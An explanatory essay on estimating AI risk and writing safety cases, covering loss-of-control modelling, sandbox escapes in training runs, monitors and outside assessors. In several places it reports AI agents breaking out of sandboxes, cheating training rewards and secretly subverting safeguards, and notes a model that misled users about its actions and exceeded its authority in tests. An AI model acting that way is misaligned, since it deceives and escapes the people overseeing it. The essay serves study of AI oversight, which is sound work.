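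The report sensibly advises against using its exact figures for decisions. Its comparisons may be more reliable, because some errors cancel. If there are really 200 gangs in the invented example, the loss doubles both with and without AI, so AI still makes it five times as large. But errors in the estimated effects of AI don't cancel, and those estimates have the least evidence behind them. The modellers also had to use two hacking tests to predict AI's effect on steps that neither test measures, such as deceiving an employee.

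### Bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, try to avoid false precision by using broad bands, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100". Their assessor works through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on. For each, she traces how it could lead to harm in society, places the likelihood and severity in bands, and records her evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

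A range reflects uncertainty better than an exact figure, but it widens when estimates are multiplied. If a disaster requires three independent steps, each with an estimated chance of 1% to 10%, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in 1,000. A company might reasonably accept a risk at the low end of that range but not at the high end. The written assumptions behind the estimates may be more useful than the final probability, because a reviewer who finds a false assumption knows which estimates to reconsider.

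### Why loss of control is harder

In their coding-agent study, Carlucci and colleagues accept that this kind of modelling can work for cyber misuse, where attackers' methods are well catalogued and decades of data exist. One of them, Kryś of SaferAI, also worked on the cyber models. But the study concludes that every stage of the method fails for loss of control. No established framework divides loss of control into quantifiable steps. No catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there is no historical rate. Tests of what models tend to do are too immature to supply the missing figures.

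Without precedents, the annual probability of a catastrophe could fall anywhere in a very wide range. Ten years without a catastrophe would, on their own, rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%, at 95% confidence. This calculation also assumes a constant probability, which is hard to believe when AI systems change every few months.

Experts can sometimes fill such gaps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the American nuclear regulator successfully uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. But those experts know how a plant works and have records for many of its parts. The ransomware experts also had a familiar crime to reason from, yet their estimates of quantities varied widely. Experts are unlikely to do better on an event that has never happened.

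*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), a more recent proposal, addresses the missing steps by dividing loss of control into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the evasion of monitoring. It splits these into 13 aspects, each with its own tests, and claims that developers can use them to predict the risk. This is a useful answer to the complaint that nobody has a way to break the problem down. But nobody can check what probability a given score corresponds to until some systems have escaped control and others with similar scores haven't. The tests also have to measure motives in models that may recognise they are being tested.

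Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts using their methods to produce different control structures and hazards. They say the methods make the analysts' judgements open to inspection but don't eliminate them. SaferAI's modellers defend their numbers similarly, because publishing an estimate lets other experts see exactly where they disagree. For loss of control, though, readers would probably trust a published 2% more than they should, and they are less likely to mistake a list of hazards for a measurement.

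### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A developer still has to decide whether to proceed, and may do so by writing a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence and a structured argument to show that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition and adds that the argument must be defensible.

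A safety case for continuing a training run might rest on three claims. This example is invented, but the doubts in the last column come from the Hugging Face break-in.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | Strong models tried to get out and failed | Agents in the real run may find a flaw that the testers missed |
| If an agent gets out, staff will stop it in time | Drills with staged escapes | Staff may mistake a real attack for part of a test |
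| Training doesn't reward breaking out | A review of the tasks and rewarded behaviour | Reviewers may not recognise some kinds of cheating |

The developer can make this argument without calculating an overall probability, and a critic can dispute a particular row. Test results alone wouldn't be enough. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails, and why it has the critical properties they require. An assurance case, a broader term for the same kind of document, records the argument and evidence for these conclusions.

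Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can quantify the potential harms of a system with a specific purpose and work out how dependable it must be. This is much harder for a general-purpose model, because someone can use even a correct answer to do harm.

On 28 September 2026, two months after the break-in, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training rewards the behaviour that scores well.) Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because new capabilities add complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

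Its first guidelines address several weaknesses that contributed to the break-in. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should:

- avoid rewarding cheating and penalise attempts to hack the test environment
- attack their own sandboxes, and every service a model could reach, using models from the run itself
- keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards
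- have a live monitor that alerts on-call staff and pauses the run automatically

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people start using the model. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it was released to the public.

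### Can anyone trust the argument?

A common worry about safety cases is that the developer who writes them also wants to proceed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve companies it graded a zero for involving internal auditors, and concluded that the companies' existing safety policies were more useful for improving their own risk management than for holding them to account. A safety case could easily have the same weakness, with a company collecting evidence for a decision it has already made.

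Supporters can answer that a written argument gives outsiders something definite to test. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

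- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests don't elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims are much easier to investigate than "the model is safe", but they aren't independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that we initially put the chance that a model has attempted subversion during internal use at 10%, and then learn that nobody has seen an attempt. If monitors would have caught one 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would have caught one only 20% of the time, it falls only to about 8%. The third claim therefore depends heavily on the fourth, and an error about detection would weaken both, much as the stolen password defeated all three safeguards.

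Words like "safe enough" imply a probability without stating it, because somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. If a safety case needs all four of its claims to be true, and a reviewer is 90% sure of each independently, she should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion. A safety case should probably include this kind of rough calculation, without presenting the 90% as a measurement.

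The hardest objection to answer is that nobody understands these models well enough. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it intractable to make an opaque model trustworthy through alignment (training it to do what people intend), and would instead rely on checks outside the model, such as monitors and barriers. OpenAI's guidelines include many such checks, but these often use AI and may share the model's blind spots. The forum post *safetycases explained how to argue an ai is safe* offers a more modest defence of safety cases, that even a sketch of one can expose gaps and assumptions and so help researchers decide what to work on. That is a good reason to write one, but if the sketch has a serious gap, the company should hold the run until it has filled the gap, even though it will lose ground to competitors.

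OpenAI has shown some willingness to bear such costs. Around the time of its proposal, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had misled users about its actions and exceeded its authority in tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts the proposed safety cases would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a huge improvement.

He is less satisfied with the outside assessors' access, which falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If staff again let a dangerous run continue, as they did in June, and an employee told Apollo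 why, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm the explanation.
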